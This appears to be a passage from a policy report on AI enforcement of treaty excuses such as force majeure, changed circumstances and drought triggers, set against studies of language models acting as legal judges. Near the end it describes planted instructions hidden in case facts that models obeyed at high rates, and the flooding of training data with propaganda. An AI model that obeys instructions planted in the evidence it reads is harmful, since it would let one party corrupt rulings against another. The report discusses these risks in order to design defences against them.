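The fixed mean also becomes less suitable if the climate dries. If average inflow fell to 1,200, the reduced duty would apply about half the time. A moving average would adjust to the drier climate, but it would also fall during a long drought and restore the full duty while the river was still low.

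#### Diverted water

Now suppose rain and snow are normal, and the upstream state digs a canal above the gauge that takes 350 units a year for its farms. The gauge records 1,150 units, and the duty falls by 360 units to 70, so the state's neighbour bears the entire loss. A judge would reject a plea of force majeure because the state caused the shortage, but the strict enforcer grants the reduction every month.

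The obvious fix is to count inflow plus withdrawals above the gauge, which returns the total to 1,500 and the duty to 100. The enforcer then needs meters on every canal and pump, a way to find hidden ones, and a definition of "withdrawal". Pumping from wells beside the river can lower it months later, and a new forest can use water without any pump. The drafters must either ignore such losses and accept some undeserved excuses, or adopt a model that estimates the natural flow and agree in advance how it works.

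A trigger could also be based on rainfall, which a government cannot divert. Spain and Portugal do this under their *Agreement on Cooperation for the Protection and Sustainable Use of the Waters* (1998), known as the Albufeira Convention. Spain is upstream on most of the rivers they share, and according to *Shaping a New Luso Spanish Convention*, growing Spanish demand had already greatly reduced the flow into Portugal. A trigger based on river flow would therefore have risked rewarding Spain for its own water use.

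The convention sets minimum flows, with exceptions for dry periods. Under the amended protocol published by the United Nations, the annual minimum on the Duero does not apply when reference rainfall is below a set threshold. OSCE's *El río Guadiana en las relaciones Hispano Lusas* lists rainfall thresholds of 65 per cent for the Duero, 70 per cent for the Miño and 60 per cent for the Tajo, each with its own reference date.

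The drought exemption for the Guadiana also depends on stored water. In a worked example from the publisher Tudor Rose, gauges had recorded 142 millimetres of rain by 1 March, below the threshold of 182. But upstream dams held 5,574 million cubic metres, and Spain would have been exempt only if they had held less than 3,150 million, so it still owed 400 million cubic metres for the year. The storage test stops a state with full reservoirs from claiming the exemption, but it could also tempt a state to empty its reservoirs before the reference date.

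These clauses show that two governments can agree on measurable excuses and keep them for decades, but not that the triggers operate automatically. *Shaping a New Luso Spanish Convention* reports that the joint commission hardly operated, and that Spain activated the dry-year exception on only one river in 2005. The Ecologist's *Shared waters* (2024) describes growing tension between the two countries as droughts become more frequent and severe. Spain and Portugal are also friendly members of the European Union, so their arrangement is weak evidence of how rivals would behave.

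#### Broken gates

In another year inflow is normal, but an earthquake destroys the dam's release gates, and the dam can release only 40 units a month. This is a clear case of force majeure. Because inflow is above the threshold, the strict enforcer still requires 100 units and penalises the state for the 60-unit shortfall.

The parties could add a trigger based on the condition of the dam's gates, whatever caused it. This would be better than a trigger for earthquakes above a certain magnitude within a certain distance of the dam, because the next failure might come from a landslide, a cyberattack or a bomb. If the outlet cannot pass the amount of water due, the duty would fall to the amount it can pass.

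That wording also excuses a government that let its gates rust or jammed them deliberately. The usual solution is to exclude failures that the state caused, but the enforcer would then have to judge fault. To avoid this, the drafters could use a measurable substitute for proper care, such as a recent inspection certificate. With a time limit for repairs, the clause would now read:

1. The upstream state owes 70 units in any month when inflow over the previous twelve months, plus metered withdrawals above the gauge, was below 1,200 units.
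2. If the outlet cannot pass the amount due, the state owes only what joint inspectors find that it can pass.
3. Paragraph 2 applies only if the outlet had a valid certificate from the joint inspectors when it failed.
4. Paragraph 2 ceases to apply twelve months after the failure.

The repaired clause gives the right result in both cases, but it depends on a network of meters and a joint inspectorate, and it can still go wrong. A state could sabotage its gates the week after an inspection. An honest state could lose its excuse because an epidemic kept the inspectors away, or because the downstream state blocked the export of a spare part and the repair took fourteen months. The inspectors also use judgment when they decide whether to certify a gate, but they do so on a routine visit, when neither government has a penalty at stake. That is probably a better time for it than the month after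 an earthquake.

### What smart contracts show about coding excuses

Lawyers and programmers have faced the same problem with smart contracts. *Contracts Ex Machina* (Werbach and Cornell, 2017) defines these as self-executing digital transactions that use decentralised cryptographic mechanisms for enforcement. A smart contract might, for example, release a payment when a shipment arrives. Werbach and Cornell note that companies were selling them as a way around traditional contract law.

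*The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* (2017) defends smart contracts as a new form of pre-emptive self-help that courts and legislatures should not discourage. A familiar example of such self-help is a device that stops a car from starting when its buyer misses a payment. But the paper accepts that courts may have to police some unconscionable contracts.

Excuses have proved hard to code. According to a summary of the handbook chapter *Challenges of Smart Contracts* (2019), smart contracts can secure performance appropriately only if they allow for valid excuses. In *Force Majeure and Excuses in Smart Contracts*, Tjong Tjin Tai (2024) argues that legal systems differ in approach but apply roughly the same test, which is what caused the non-performance and whether it can be attributed to the party that failed to perform. He thinks code can handle this general structure but in practice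 may only approximate the finer points of contract law. One of the main problems he identifies is finding the actual cause, which was also the river clause's difficulty with the canal and the rusted gates.

A smart contract also needs an oracle, an outside data feed that reports events in the world. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitration Smart Contracts Part 2* (2018) calls this a potential point of failure, since an oracle might supply wrong data or go out of business. The second risk matters more for a treaty meant to last fifty years. Many loan contracts tied their interest to LIBOR, a benchmark rate for lending between banks. As LIBOR was being phased out, the United States Congress passed a law in 2022 that supplied a replacement for American contracts with no workable alternative. No legislature could do that for two states whose treaty depended on a discontinued satellite, so the treaty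 should name a substitute for each data source.

Some designers have people supply the data feed. Thompson Coburn's *Are Smart Contracts Smart Enough* (2020) considers a contract interrupted by COVID-19 and proposes a "dispute resolution oracle", through which outside experts or mediators would confirm that there was a pandemic and that the parties could not perform. The program would then act on their answer. This may be a sensible design, but it abandons the strict view because people would again be judging an open-ended plea.

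The evidence from smart contracts is limited. These works are mostly legal analysis and do not measure how often coded excuses fail. A private party can also usually ask a court to reverse an unjust payment, whereas a state penalised by an AI enforcer might have no such recourse.

### Two chemical weapons treaties under technological change

A detailed text may also age worse than a short one. A political scientist has tested this by comparing two treaties on chemical weapons and running an experiment with lawyers. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 has fewer than 350 words and bans the wartime use of poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is about 200 pages long and lists chemicals by their structure.

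In 1965 the world learned that American and South Vietnamese forces were using new, stronger tear gases in combat. The United States had not joined the protocol, but in 1969 Richard Nixon's government wanted to join. An internal review concluded that opinion probably favoured reading the ban as covering tear gas, and only Australia and Portugal were willing to support the American view openly. In 1975 President Ford renounced most wartime use of tear gas, and the United States joined.

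The convention's lists did not include novichok, a nerve agent of Soviet origin, when attackers used it against the Russian defector Sergei Skripal in England in 2018. Russia objected to the first proposals to add it, and the new entries took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack. Two months later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was still not listed.

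In a writing contest with about $25,000 in prizes, 450 law students and practising lawyers wrote advice on whether a fictional treaty restricted a new satellite. The researcher randomly varied whether the treaty's terms were specific or general, whether the satellite's orbit was of a new kind, and whether the client was a neutral registration office or the government that had invented the satellite. Lawyers with the specific text readily applied it to the ordinary satellite but were reluctant to apply it to the novel one, an estimated effect of nearly five points on a seven-point scale. Lawyers with the general text tended to conclude that it restricted both satellites, and the client's identity made little difference to their conclusion.

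The experiment is stronger evidence than the historical comparison, although it involved one imaginary treaty and people trained at American law schools. The comparison depends on the convention's lists being complete, and they are not. The convention defines a chemical weapon to include any toxic chemical that a state intends for a prohibited purpose, and the lists mainly determine what states must declare and inspectors monitor. Britain and its allies accused Russia of a breach in 2018, before the lists were changed. Ford presented his decision as national policy and did not concede that the protocol covered tear gas.

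The novichok case still shows a risk of the strict view. A laboratory can check a sample against a list but cannot measure a state's purpose, so an enforcer restricted to measurable terms would have had only the lists and would have missed novichok both times.

The study was about prohibitions, and nobody has run the same experiment on excuses. If general wording has a similar effect on excuses, it would cover more unforeseen disasters and also more pretexts. Drafters may be helped by the study's distinction between general terms, which cover a broad category, and vague terms, which have unclear boundaries. "Any physical failure of the outlet" is general but fairly clear, whereas "serious difficulty" is vague. A strict treaty can use general triggers and avoid vague ones.

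### Gaps and amendments

Defenders of the strict view can accept that their enforcer will sometimes punish a state for a shortfall caused by an earthquake. They think certainty is worth this harm, which the parties can reduce. If the upstream state knows that earthquakes are no excuse, it can build stronger gates, buy insurance or ask for a lower duty at the start. The treaty can also cap the penalty. A modest payment for 60 missing units is tolerable even when the state is blameless, and the money helps the farmers who went without water. The argument is much weaker if the penalties are military or irreversible.

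The other reply is that the parties can amend the treaty when a gap appears, but they are more likely to agree on an amendment before anyone knows who will benefit from it. Once the gates have collapsed, the downstream state has a reason to refuse because it is collecting penalties. Under many treaties a state might still agree because it could need the same leniency later, but the downstream state will never operate the dam, so it lacks that reason.

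How easily the parties can amend the treaty also depends on how they build the enforcer. *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* distinguishes strong smart contracts from weak ones by how hard they are to revoke or modify. States want a strong enforcer so that no government can change the terms alone, but they need to be able to change its instructions when they all agree. For a river treaty between two governments, it would be enough to give each a key and require both keys for any change. If a treaty had a hundred parties and changes required unanimity, any one of them could keep a bad clause in force.

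## The view that the AI enforcer should decide as a judge would

A strict enforcer penalises a blameless state when no trigger clause covers its misfortune, and the neighbour collecting the penalties can block an amendment. An enforcer with a judge's powers could excuse the state without that neighbour's consent. It would hear the plea, apply the legal tests for impossibility, changed circumstances, force majeure or necessity to events nobody had predicted, and rule. The parties could still write trigger clauses for common hardships such as dry years and leave the rest to the AI.

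### The case for an AI judge

Human judges and arbitrators often rule too late to affect what happens. By the time the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitrators ruled, the agents' term on Hao was over, and the first award on Argentina's crisis came about three years after the emergency law. If downstream farmers need water in July, a ruling three years later can only give them money. An AI that already had the gauge readings and turbine logs could make a provisional ruling within days and revise it as more evidence arrived.

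It could also read far more than a tribunal can. Three or five arbitrators rely mostly on the documents that the lawyers choose to show them. An AI could go through fifty years of dam logs, both delegations' notes and every comparable treaty. According to *Treaty-Following AI*, the amount of text leading language models can take in at once has grown about thirtyfold a year since mid-2023. Reading more would help most with the basis of consent and the state's own contribution, because the evidence on both is usually scattered through archives.

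A single AI enforcer would also apply the same method to every state. Today a rich government can hire better lawyers than a poor one, and a powerful government can stay away from the hearing, as India did. Whether Argentina's pleas succeeded depended partly on which arbitrators heard them.

Unlike a judge, an AI has no nationality. The International Court of Justice allows a state with no national on the bench to appoint a judge for its own case, which suggests that governments do not expect judges to be wholly detached from their countries. But whoever builds an AI can bias it. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that a company could skew a model's legal answers through further training or hidden instructions, and that a model built by a government might arouse even more suspicion. They suggest publishing the instructions, although each state would still have to verify that the system in use follows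 them. The parties could also submit the same dispute twice, swapping the states' names the second time. A different ruling would reveal a bias, but identical rulings would be weaker evidence of impartiality, because the system might recognise the states from other details, such as the geography of a river.

Governments could ask an AI judge in advance how it would rule, which partly answers an objection that supporters of the strict view will raise, that nobody can predict what a judge will do. Before digging a canal, the upstream state could ask a copy of the enforcer whether the canal would defeat a later plea of drought, and repeat the question for a hundred variations. No court could answer so many hypothetical questions. A government might also use the answers to find out which version of the facts would win, so each state should be able to see all of the other's questions.

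### The reasoning loop in *Treaty-Following AI*

*Treaty-Following AI* describes a procedure that an AI judge could start from, though its purpose is to let a state's own AI agent check its conduct. Before the agent accepts an instruction or acts on it, it writes out its reasoning in roughly these steps:

1. It looks for treaty problems in the instruction or in its plan for carrying it out.
2. It identifies any provision that the action might breach and works through the plausible interpretations.
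3. If the text is unclear, it consults other rules of international law, or the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty, and ranks the interpretations.
4. It estimates whether the likelihood of a breach is within the level of legal risk that the treaty accepts.
5. If the risk is too high, it refuses. Otherwise it may go ahead.

Suppose a minister orders the software at the upstream dam to release all of July's 100 units in the last three days of the month. The software estimates a 70 per cent chance that the treaty allows any timing within the month and a 30 per cent chance that it requires a steady flow. If the treaty allows at most a 10 per cent risk of breach, the software refuses and proposes a steady release.

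Refusing is fairly safe for an agent that doubts whether it may act, but an enforcer that doubts a plea has no similarly safe option. Rejecting the plea may punish a blameless state, and accepting it may deprive the neighbour of water it is owed. The enforcer therefore needs a rule for who loses when the evidence is unclear, and the loop does not include one.

The loop's interpretations also bind only the agent, and Maas and Olasunkanmi treat them as an internal check on its behaviour. An enforcer's interpretation would bind both states, so who holds the power to interpret matters much more.

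### Seven steps for a plea of excuse

*Treaty-Following AI* does not apply its loop to excuses. The seven steps below are this report's own extension of that loop, and nobody has built or tested a system that follows them. Whenever a step depends on an unclear legal term, the enforcer would rank the possible interpretations, as in the paper's loop.

1. Receive the plea. The state names the ground, the duty it affects and the result it wants. The enforcer does not raise excuses on a state's behalf. The other state has time to object, normally at least three months under the Vienna Convention if the plea is to end or suspend the treaty. Meanwhile, any disputed penalty goes into an escrow account.
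2. Assign the burden of proof. The state that pleads an excuse must prove it. The treaty should specify who must prove that the state contributed to its own difficulty, a point that was disputed after *LG&E*.
3. Reconstruct the basis of consent. For a plea of changed circumstances, the enforcer searches the negotiating records for what both delegations assumed and which risks they discussed.
4. Test causation and contribution. The enforcer models what would have happened without the event, and then without the state's own conduct. It applies the exclusion that belongs to the ground pleaded.
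5. Choose between suspension and termination. If the state has asked to end the treaty, the enforcer considers whether the difficulty is permanent or whether suspension would be enough.
6. Set a review date. A suspension lapses on that date unless the state shows that its grounds still exist.
7. Publish reasons. The enforcer identifies the evidence for each finding, the interpretations it rejected and the closest decisions it had to make.

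The need for reasons came up in August 2025, when more than forty scholars met in Cambridge to discuss law-following AI, meaning AI agents that refuse to break the law. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, published in May 2026, summarises the discussions without claiming a consensus. According to the proceedings, predicting a judgment may be useful, but legal systems also depend on explanations. One technique presented at the workshop was the argument graph, which represents each legal argument symbolically and links it to the conclusions it supports, so a reader can check the reasoning step by step. Researchers have used such graphs to analyse the ownership of wild animals and the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights.

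A graph of the reasoning in a ruling on an excuse could show the losing government that the whole result depended on one reading of one word. It would not prove that the system reasoned that way, because a language model's stated reasons can differ from what produced its answer. Human judges also often leave parts of their reasoning out of their opinions intentionally, according to research cited in Lawfare's proceedings.

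### A river that has shrunk by 40 per cent

Suppose the river treaty is fifty years old and has no trigger clause. When the two states signed it, the river brought an average of 2,500 units a year to the upstream dam, and the upstream state promised to release 1,200 of them, or 100 a month. Over the past twenty years the flow has fallen by 40 per cent, to 1,500 units a year. The upstream state can still release 1,200, but that leaves it only 300, down from 1,300. It pleads a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 and asks to suspend the treaty.

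Impossibility and force majeure would not help the upstream state, because it can still perform. The downstream government objects that upstream wells have caused part of the decline. Using its model, the enforcer estimates that thinner snow and hotter summers caused 750 of the 1,000 lost units and the wells caused 250. Under Article 62 the wells count against the upstream state only if the pumping breached an international obligation, such as the duty not to cause significant harm to other states on a river. In this example, the pumping breached no international obligation.

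The enforcer then searches the negotiating records. Both delegations had used the 2,500-unit average to work out the monthly release. They had also discussed drought, but nobody had mentioned a permanent decline. The upstream delegation had asked for a lower duty in dry years but dropped the request when the downstream state agreed to pay a third of the dam's cost.

#### Where two careful judges could disagree

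Two judges could read the minutes accurately and still disagree about whether the upstream state bears the risk of a permanent decline. One might conclude that the state had accepted money to bear the risk of low water, and that a permanent decline is low water that lasts, so the parties had foreseen the risk and allocated it. The other might notice that the delegations had spent an afternoon on how quickly the reservoir would refill after a drought. Since that discussion made sense only if they expected the river to recover, this judge might conclude that the upstream state had never agreed to bear the risk that it would not.

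They might also disagree about whether the decline has radically transformed the duty. One judge would say that performance has only become more burdensome, because the treaty still requires the same 100 units a month and the upstream state can release them. The other would say that a duty to pass on 48 per cent of the river has become a duty to pass on 80 per cent. The Indus award rejected India's reliance on climate change, but it gives the first judge only limited support because this treaty, unlike the Indus treaty, requires a fixed volume, which takes a larger share of the river as the flow falls.

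An AI could express its uncertainty as probabilities. Suppose it reaches these estimates:

| Condition of Article 62 | Main evidence | Estimated chance that the plea meets it |
|---|---|---|
| The circumstance existed at signature | Flow records from the time | 100% |
| The change is fundamental | A 40% fall, with little prospect of recovery | 90% |
| The old flow was an essential basis of both states' consent | Both delegations calculated the release from it | 90% |
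| The parties did not foresee the change | The minutes cover drought but not permanent decline | 60% |
| The change radically transforms the duty | The release takes 80% of the river instead of 48% | 60% |

The plea succeeds if the upstream state must show that each condition is more likely met than not, but fails if it must show that the plea as a whole is more likely right than wrong. If the estimates are independent, the chance that the plea meets all five conditions is only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 29 per cent. Human judges can leave this problem unresolved because they usually take the conditions one at a time and seldom put numbers on them. The designers of an AI enforcer that used probabilities would have to choose a rule.

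The two estimates of 60 per cent are also less objective than they look. They depend on how the system interprets legal language, so more evidence about the river would not change them much. Lawfare's proceedings discuss whether a law-following AI should be a textualist, which gives most weight to the wording, or a purposivist, which gives most weight to what the law is for. A textualist enforcer might decide that the duty has not changed because the treaty still requires 100 units. A purposivist one might decide that the treaty was meant to share a river, and that taking four-fifths of it is no longer sharing. The engineers who trained the system could therefore unknowingly settle the plea years before anyone makes it.

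Another difficulty is that Article 62 allows a state to end or suspend a treaty but not to rewrite it, and the release is too central to this treaty for the enforcer to suspend that clause alone. Unless the parties have given the enforcer power to adjust the amount, it must choose between 100 units a month and none, even though many people would think 60 fair because it cuts the duty in the same proportion as the flow. A judge who thought the plea fairly strong might still reject it to avoid leaving the downstream state with no right to any water. If the enforcer accepted the plea, it would have good reason to set an early review date, because the suspension would put pressure on both governments to agree on a new amount.

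### Planted and falsified evidence

Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires an interpreter to consider how the parties have applied a treaty in practice. The two governments can keep the treaty text in a secure archive, but evidence of their practice is spread across statements, reports and news articles, and a government could add to it. The upstream ministry might publish hundreds of technical notes describing the 100 units as a target that both sides adjust to the flow. An AI that gave weight to repetition might conclude that the downstream state had accepted a flexible duty.

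The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, whom Maas and Olasunkanmi quote, fear that a model's answers about international law could depend more on how much text supports a position than on who wrote it. Political propagandists have probably already tried to influence language models by publishing large amounts of text. *Treaty-Following AI* cites 2025 studies of the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that produced as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33 per cent of the time.

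Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that human lawyers face the same danger, especially if they use chatbots for research. They suggest that treaty-following agents could rely only on authenticated records of practice under their own treaty. The agents' own decisions might also serve as evidence of practice. Each agent would record tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year, so a few forgeries would not outweigh them. They admit that whether such decisions count as a state's practice is contentious.

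An authenticated register would stop outsiders from adding false material and should protect the interpretation of routine duties fairly well, but it would do less to protect rulings on excuses. The agents' records would mostly show how the upstream state operated its gates in ordinary months, whereas a plea may depend on whether a ministry ignored a warning about a slope. The ministry holds the files on that warning, and a digital signature can prove that the ministry submitted a file but not that the file is true. The treaty could reduce this problem by requiring each government to deposit sealed copies of maintenance reports as soon as its engineers write them. A dishonest ministry would then have to falsify a report before it knew which ones would matter. The enforcer could also compare the reports with satellite images and with readings from the other state's instruments.

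Some negotiating records are scattered, and others are closed to outsiders, including those of virtually all agreements that the Council of Europe has sponsored. For a new treaty, the two delegations could sign and deposit agreed minutes. But negotiators who knew that an AI would later search the minutes for the basis of consent would fill them with statements that helped their side, and the other side would have to contradict each one. Negotiators might also hold their frankest discussions off the record.

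### Unorthodox conclusions

An AI that honestly applies the law might still reach a conclusion that almost no lawyer would accept. In *Law-Following AI*, an article in the *Fordham Law Review*, O'Keefe et al. (2025) warn that an AI relying on its own judgment of the legal materials might reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions", and that a readiness to act on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. A human arbitrator with an eccentric theory usually has to persuade colleagues, and a state can ignore the award, but an AI enforcer could carry out its theory the same day. If one system enforced many treaties, it might apply the same mistake to all of them.

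O'Keefe's article considers having the AI follow its prediction of what a court would decide, which would keep its decisions close to those of an existing human authority. American federal courts do something similar when they apply state law and must predict how the state's highest court would rule. The AI's prediction would have to exclude rulings obtained by bribing a judge or hiding evidence. The article also points out that some legal questions are unlikely ever to reach a court, which makes it hard to predict how a court would decide them.

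Many disputes about treaty excuses are of that kind. Given the International Court of Justice's record on changed circumstances, an AI that predicted the Court's rulings would also reject the upstream state's plea, almost regardless of what the minutes recorded. Its decisions would be orthodox, but on Article 62 they would be much like the strict enforcer's.

Maas and Olasunkanmi propose a better check, a human tribunal attached to the treaty. The tribunal could rule on both real and hypothetical disputes, and the AI would reason from both kinds of ruling. For the river treaty, the tribunal could decide thirty imaginary pleas before the enforcer started work, including one based on a 40 per cent decline. Both governments would then know how the enforcer should treat such a case, and they could object before a real one arose. The tribunal might gradually move away from what the states intended,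 but it could also correct outdated rulings, which a fixed text cannot do.

Even if the AI reached the same conclusions as a judge, acting on all of them could cause trouble. Participants at the Cambridge workshop discussed perfect enforcement, in which no violation escapes notice. People often resent it even when they approve of the law, and Lawfare's proceedings cite a speed camera that Zurich scrapped after it had generated millions in fines. States that share a river often overlook small water shortfalls. An enforcer that penalised every shortfall would force governments to plead excuses for problems that their engineers now settle by telephone, so the treaty should set a threshold below which shortfalls are not penalised.

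### The best reading and the defensible one

A neutral judge looks for the best interpretation of a treaty, while a government's lawyers look for a defensible one that serves their client. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would deploy AI agents that ignored this difference, so each state's agents might lean towards readings that favour that state. They think the parties could tolerate this if the agents' readings differed only in minor ways and every agent still respected the treaty's core.

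That reply works less well for excuses, where the two readings may be 100 units apart. The upstream state's agents would conclude that the treaty no longer bound their state, and the downstream state's agents would conclude that it still did. This is a good reason to give the decision to a single enforcer that both states control. Each government could keep its own AI as an advocate, instructed to find the most favourable defensible reading, and the enforcer would choose between the two readings.

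However, the states' partiality would then affect how they designed the enforcer. The upstream government expects to plead excuses and would want a lenient system, while the downstream government expects to oppose them and would want a strict one. The two governments might find it easier to bargain over the thirty imaginary pleas than over how lenient the system should be in general, because each could concede a plea about a landslide in return for the ruling it wants on one about wells.

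## How well AI systems make legal judgments of this kind

No published experiment appears to have asked an AI system to rule on a plea under Article 62 or a state's plea of force majeure. Researchers have tested language models as appeal judges, advocates, examiners and readers of contracts, tasks that resemble ruling on such a plea to varying degrees. The best-known results come from models of 2024 and 2025, which newer models have since overtaken, so they are better evidence of which weaknesses to look for than of how well today's systems perform.

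### Precedent, sympathy and open standards

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war-crimes case, repeating an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. Both the judges and the model received the facts, the briefs, and summaries of the statute and the lower court's opinion. The appeal had four versions, which independently varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent.

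GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. Students in the earlier experiment had decided the same way, and professional judges the opposite way. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt the model to judge more like the professionals. They call it a formalist, meaning a judge who follows the legal rules and disregards wider considerations such as sympathy.

An enforcer that disregards pity would be harder to manipulate. But suffering is sometimes relevant to an excuse. Major Mafart's illness was relevant, while Captain Prieur's wish to see her dying father was not. *Judge AI* varied only a kind of sympathy that the law gave the judge no reason to consider, so it does not show whether a model can tell relevant hardship from irrelevant hardship.

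The simulated appeal also had a precedent to follow. The plea of changed circumstances has failed in nearly all the precedents, so a model as formalist as GPT-4o might simply reject the next such plea.

A later experiment compared judges with a GPT model on choice of law, the question of which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. Some versions used a fixed rule and others a more open standard. The judges made errors under both, with somewhat fewer under the rule, although the difference was not statistically significant. The model made no errors. Posner discussed this work in an April 2026 lecture. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he suggested that such consistency might also be a weakness, because law students apply the law just as rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges.

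This is the most encouraging result for an AI judge, because most pleas of excuse depend on a standard. However, researchers can count errors only if the standard gives a right answer on the facts they supply. The "radically transform" test may not give one when a river has shrunk by 40 per cent. A model could decide such cases arbitrarily even if it never errs in cases that have a right answer.

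### Advocacy and research in international law

In the Philip C. Jessup competition, law students argue an imaginary case before the International Court of Justice. For *GenAI as an International Lawyer*, Charlotin and Ridi (2025) had Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o write ten complete memorials, or written pleadings, with minimal human help. The organisers added them anonymously to the pool, and judges who did not know their origin gave them average to superior scores, some close to perfect. In their comments, however, the judges identified factual errors, invented citations and superficial legal analysis.

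This evidence is about advocacy, and it should worry anyone designing an enforcer. A government that wants to escape a treaty needs a persuasive pleading, and models could already write one in 2025. The enforcer has the harder job of noticing when a persuasive pleading rests on weak analysis.

The memorials did not argue an excuse either. In *Philip C. Jessup Moot Court Competition*, published by the Max Planck Institute for international law, a Heidelberg team lists the four issues in the 2025 problem: a treaty's clause on disputes, the immunity of officials, rival claims to a presidency, and the effect of receding coastlines on maritime zones. The last is the closest to an excuse because it concerns how a physical change affects legal rights, but it does not cover whether the change releases a state from a duty.

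Two international lawyers tested the research skills of ChatGPT and Meta AI by questioning them about customary law. ChatGPT correctly explained that a customary rule requires general state practice and a belief that the law requires that practice. It also rejected weak claims, such as a customary right to a territorial sea of fifteen nautical miles. The questioning took less than forty minutes and produced more than forty pages of material.

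ChatGPT named ten countries of the Global South as accepting the rule in the Articles on State Responsibility that a state is responsible for private groups it directs or controls. When asked for sources, it supplied one link for all ten, to a report on the equality of lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people in Africa, which did not record any of those states' views on the rule. It also claimed that Australia had objected to Peru's 200-mile territorial sea, but withdrew the claim when asked for proof. On a question about reservations to treaties, it confused two legal approaches, and the two models disagreed about whether the United States had persistently objected to one of those approaches.

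The lawyers concluded that the models simulate the search for customary law without carrying it out. They relied partly on ChatGPT's explanations of itself, which described it as looking for state practice and belief in one conversation and as predicting the next word in another. The same process produced both explanations, so neither is good evidence of how the model works, and the failed citations are better evidence.

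An enforcer that reconstructs the basis of consent would need to do similar research in a treaty's negotiating records. Systems that can search an archive and quote from it should invent fewer sources, but a quotation would not prove that the quoted document determined the system's conclusion.

### Reworded pleas and planted instructions

A ruling on an excuse should not depend on how the government's lawyers phrased the plea. *Cited but Not Consulted* (October 2026) tested this on five small open models with 8 to 14 billion weights, using questions about human rights cases. When the researchers reworded a question but kept the facts and the legal authority the same, between 13.8 and 23.3 per cent of verdicts changed, depending on the model. When they altered the authority that should have guided the verdict, 31.0 to 58.6 per cent changed. The models therefore responded to the law as well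 as the wording.

The researchers also added a false registry note to the case facts, with an instruction to find a violation regardless of the facts. The models followed it in 73.3 to 96.4 per cent of cases. An upstream ministry could hide a similar note in ten thousand pages of turbine logs.

These figures may not apply to leading models, which are much larger. But even a modest sensitivity to wording would matter if governments could test drafts on a copy of the enforcer before filing a plea. If each new draft independently had a 20 per cent chance of turning a rejection into an acceptance, a government that tried five would have about a two-in-three chance of finding one that worked. The parties would need to limit such testing, or have the enforcer rule on several neutral rewordings of every plea and treat a split among the rulings as a sign that the case is close.

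Some American judges have asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of legal terms, and treaty interpretation also starts from ordinary meaning. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that models' answers to such questions were not robust to changes in wording and correlated at best moderately with people's answers.

### Agreement with people on what is reasonable

Whether neglect defeats a plea of force majeure depends largely on what a reasonable government would have done about a warning. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) studied a similar question. In September it compared 26 models from six companies with 500 people who had judged the reasonableness of the same legal scenarios. The models' answers were statistically distinguishable from the people's but often fell within the same range. The models also tended to favour governments and corporations, and their answers were closer to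 those of white, male, older and more educated respondents.

The leaning towards governments is hard to interpret in disputes between states, because there is a government on each side. It might make a model readier to believe a ministry than the ministry's own engineers. In the Argentine cases, a government faced corporations, so a leaning towards both would not predict a winner. The 500 people were also not international lawyers, and a model could share the public's sense of what is reasonable but misjudge how much care one state owes another.

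#### When the lawyers themselves disagree

Agreement with people is harder to measure when trained people disagree, as the tribunals that ruled on Argentina's crisis did. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 models graded the same 15 bar-exam answers. On the answers where the examiners split two to one, 22 models graded in or near the majority's range. Only GPT-5.4 Nano approached the minority's range, and it did not consistently score within it.

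Although grading an essay differs from deciding a case and 15 answers is a small sample, the result suggests that consulting several models may add little, because they may all share the same reading. The study also warns that choosing a model because it agrees with a human panel builds the majority's reading into it. If Argentina and the United States had chosen an AI enforcer in 2007 because it agreed with the published awards, it would probably have rejected necessity in every later case. Its rulings would have been consistent, but they would have concealed that competent arbitrators disagreed.

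*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. It let models answer "hard to say", and they chose that answer more often on questions where three human annotators disagreed. For most models, the most common mismatch with annotators was that the model answered "hard to say" and the annotator gave a definite answer. If the same holds for pleas of excuse, an AI enforcer could at least identify the close cases, though it would still need instructions for handling them.

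*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that asking a model what a legal text means assumes both that one correct answer exists and that a capable model can reliably supply it. Critics have mostly attacked the second assumption. Better models would weaken that criticism, but not a challenge to the first assumption. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) raises another objection that a high test score would not answer: anyone, human or computer, can put words on a page, and supporters of these tools have no plausible account of what else makes those words a legitimate interpretation.

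Models from different developers may also disagree. Rizner, who works for a legal software company, argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that choosing a model has become a legal judgment. He and a colleague have studied how models differ on breach and remedies. Lawyers have long argued about whether a party that breaks a contract commits a wrong or simply chooses to pay instead of performing. A model that leaned towards the second view might give excuses little weight, because a state that could not perform could always pay.

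### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

A losing government would want reasons, and language models write fluent ones, but Posner doubts that the reasons a model gives are what led to its decision. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, found that this can be hard to check, because the closed model it examined did substantial reasoning that the provider charged for but never showed to the user. The assessment the user reads may therefore leave out whatever produced the verdict.

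The same study found that the model tended to default to the most common outcome. In the study's freedom of expression cases, that default would lead the model to misjudge the minority in which the restriction was justified. A model could likewise reject a deserving plea of changed circumstances by default, then justify the rejection with a careful opinion about foreseeability.

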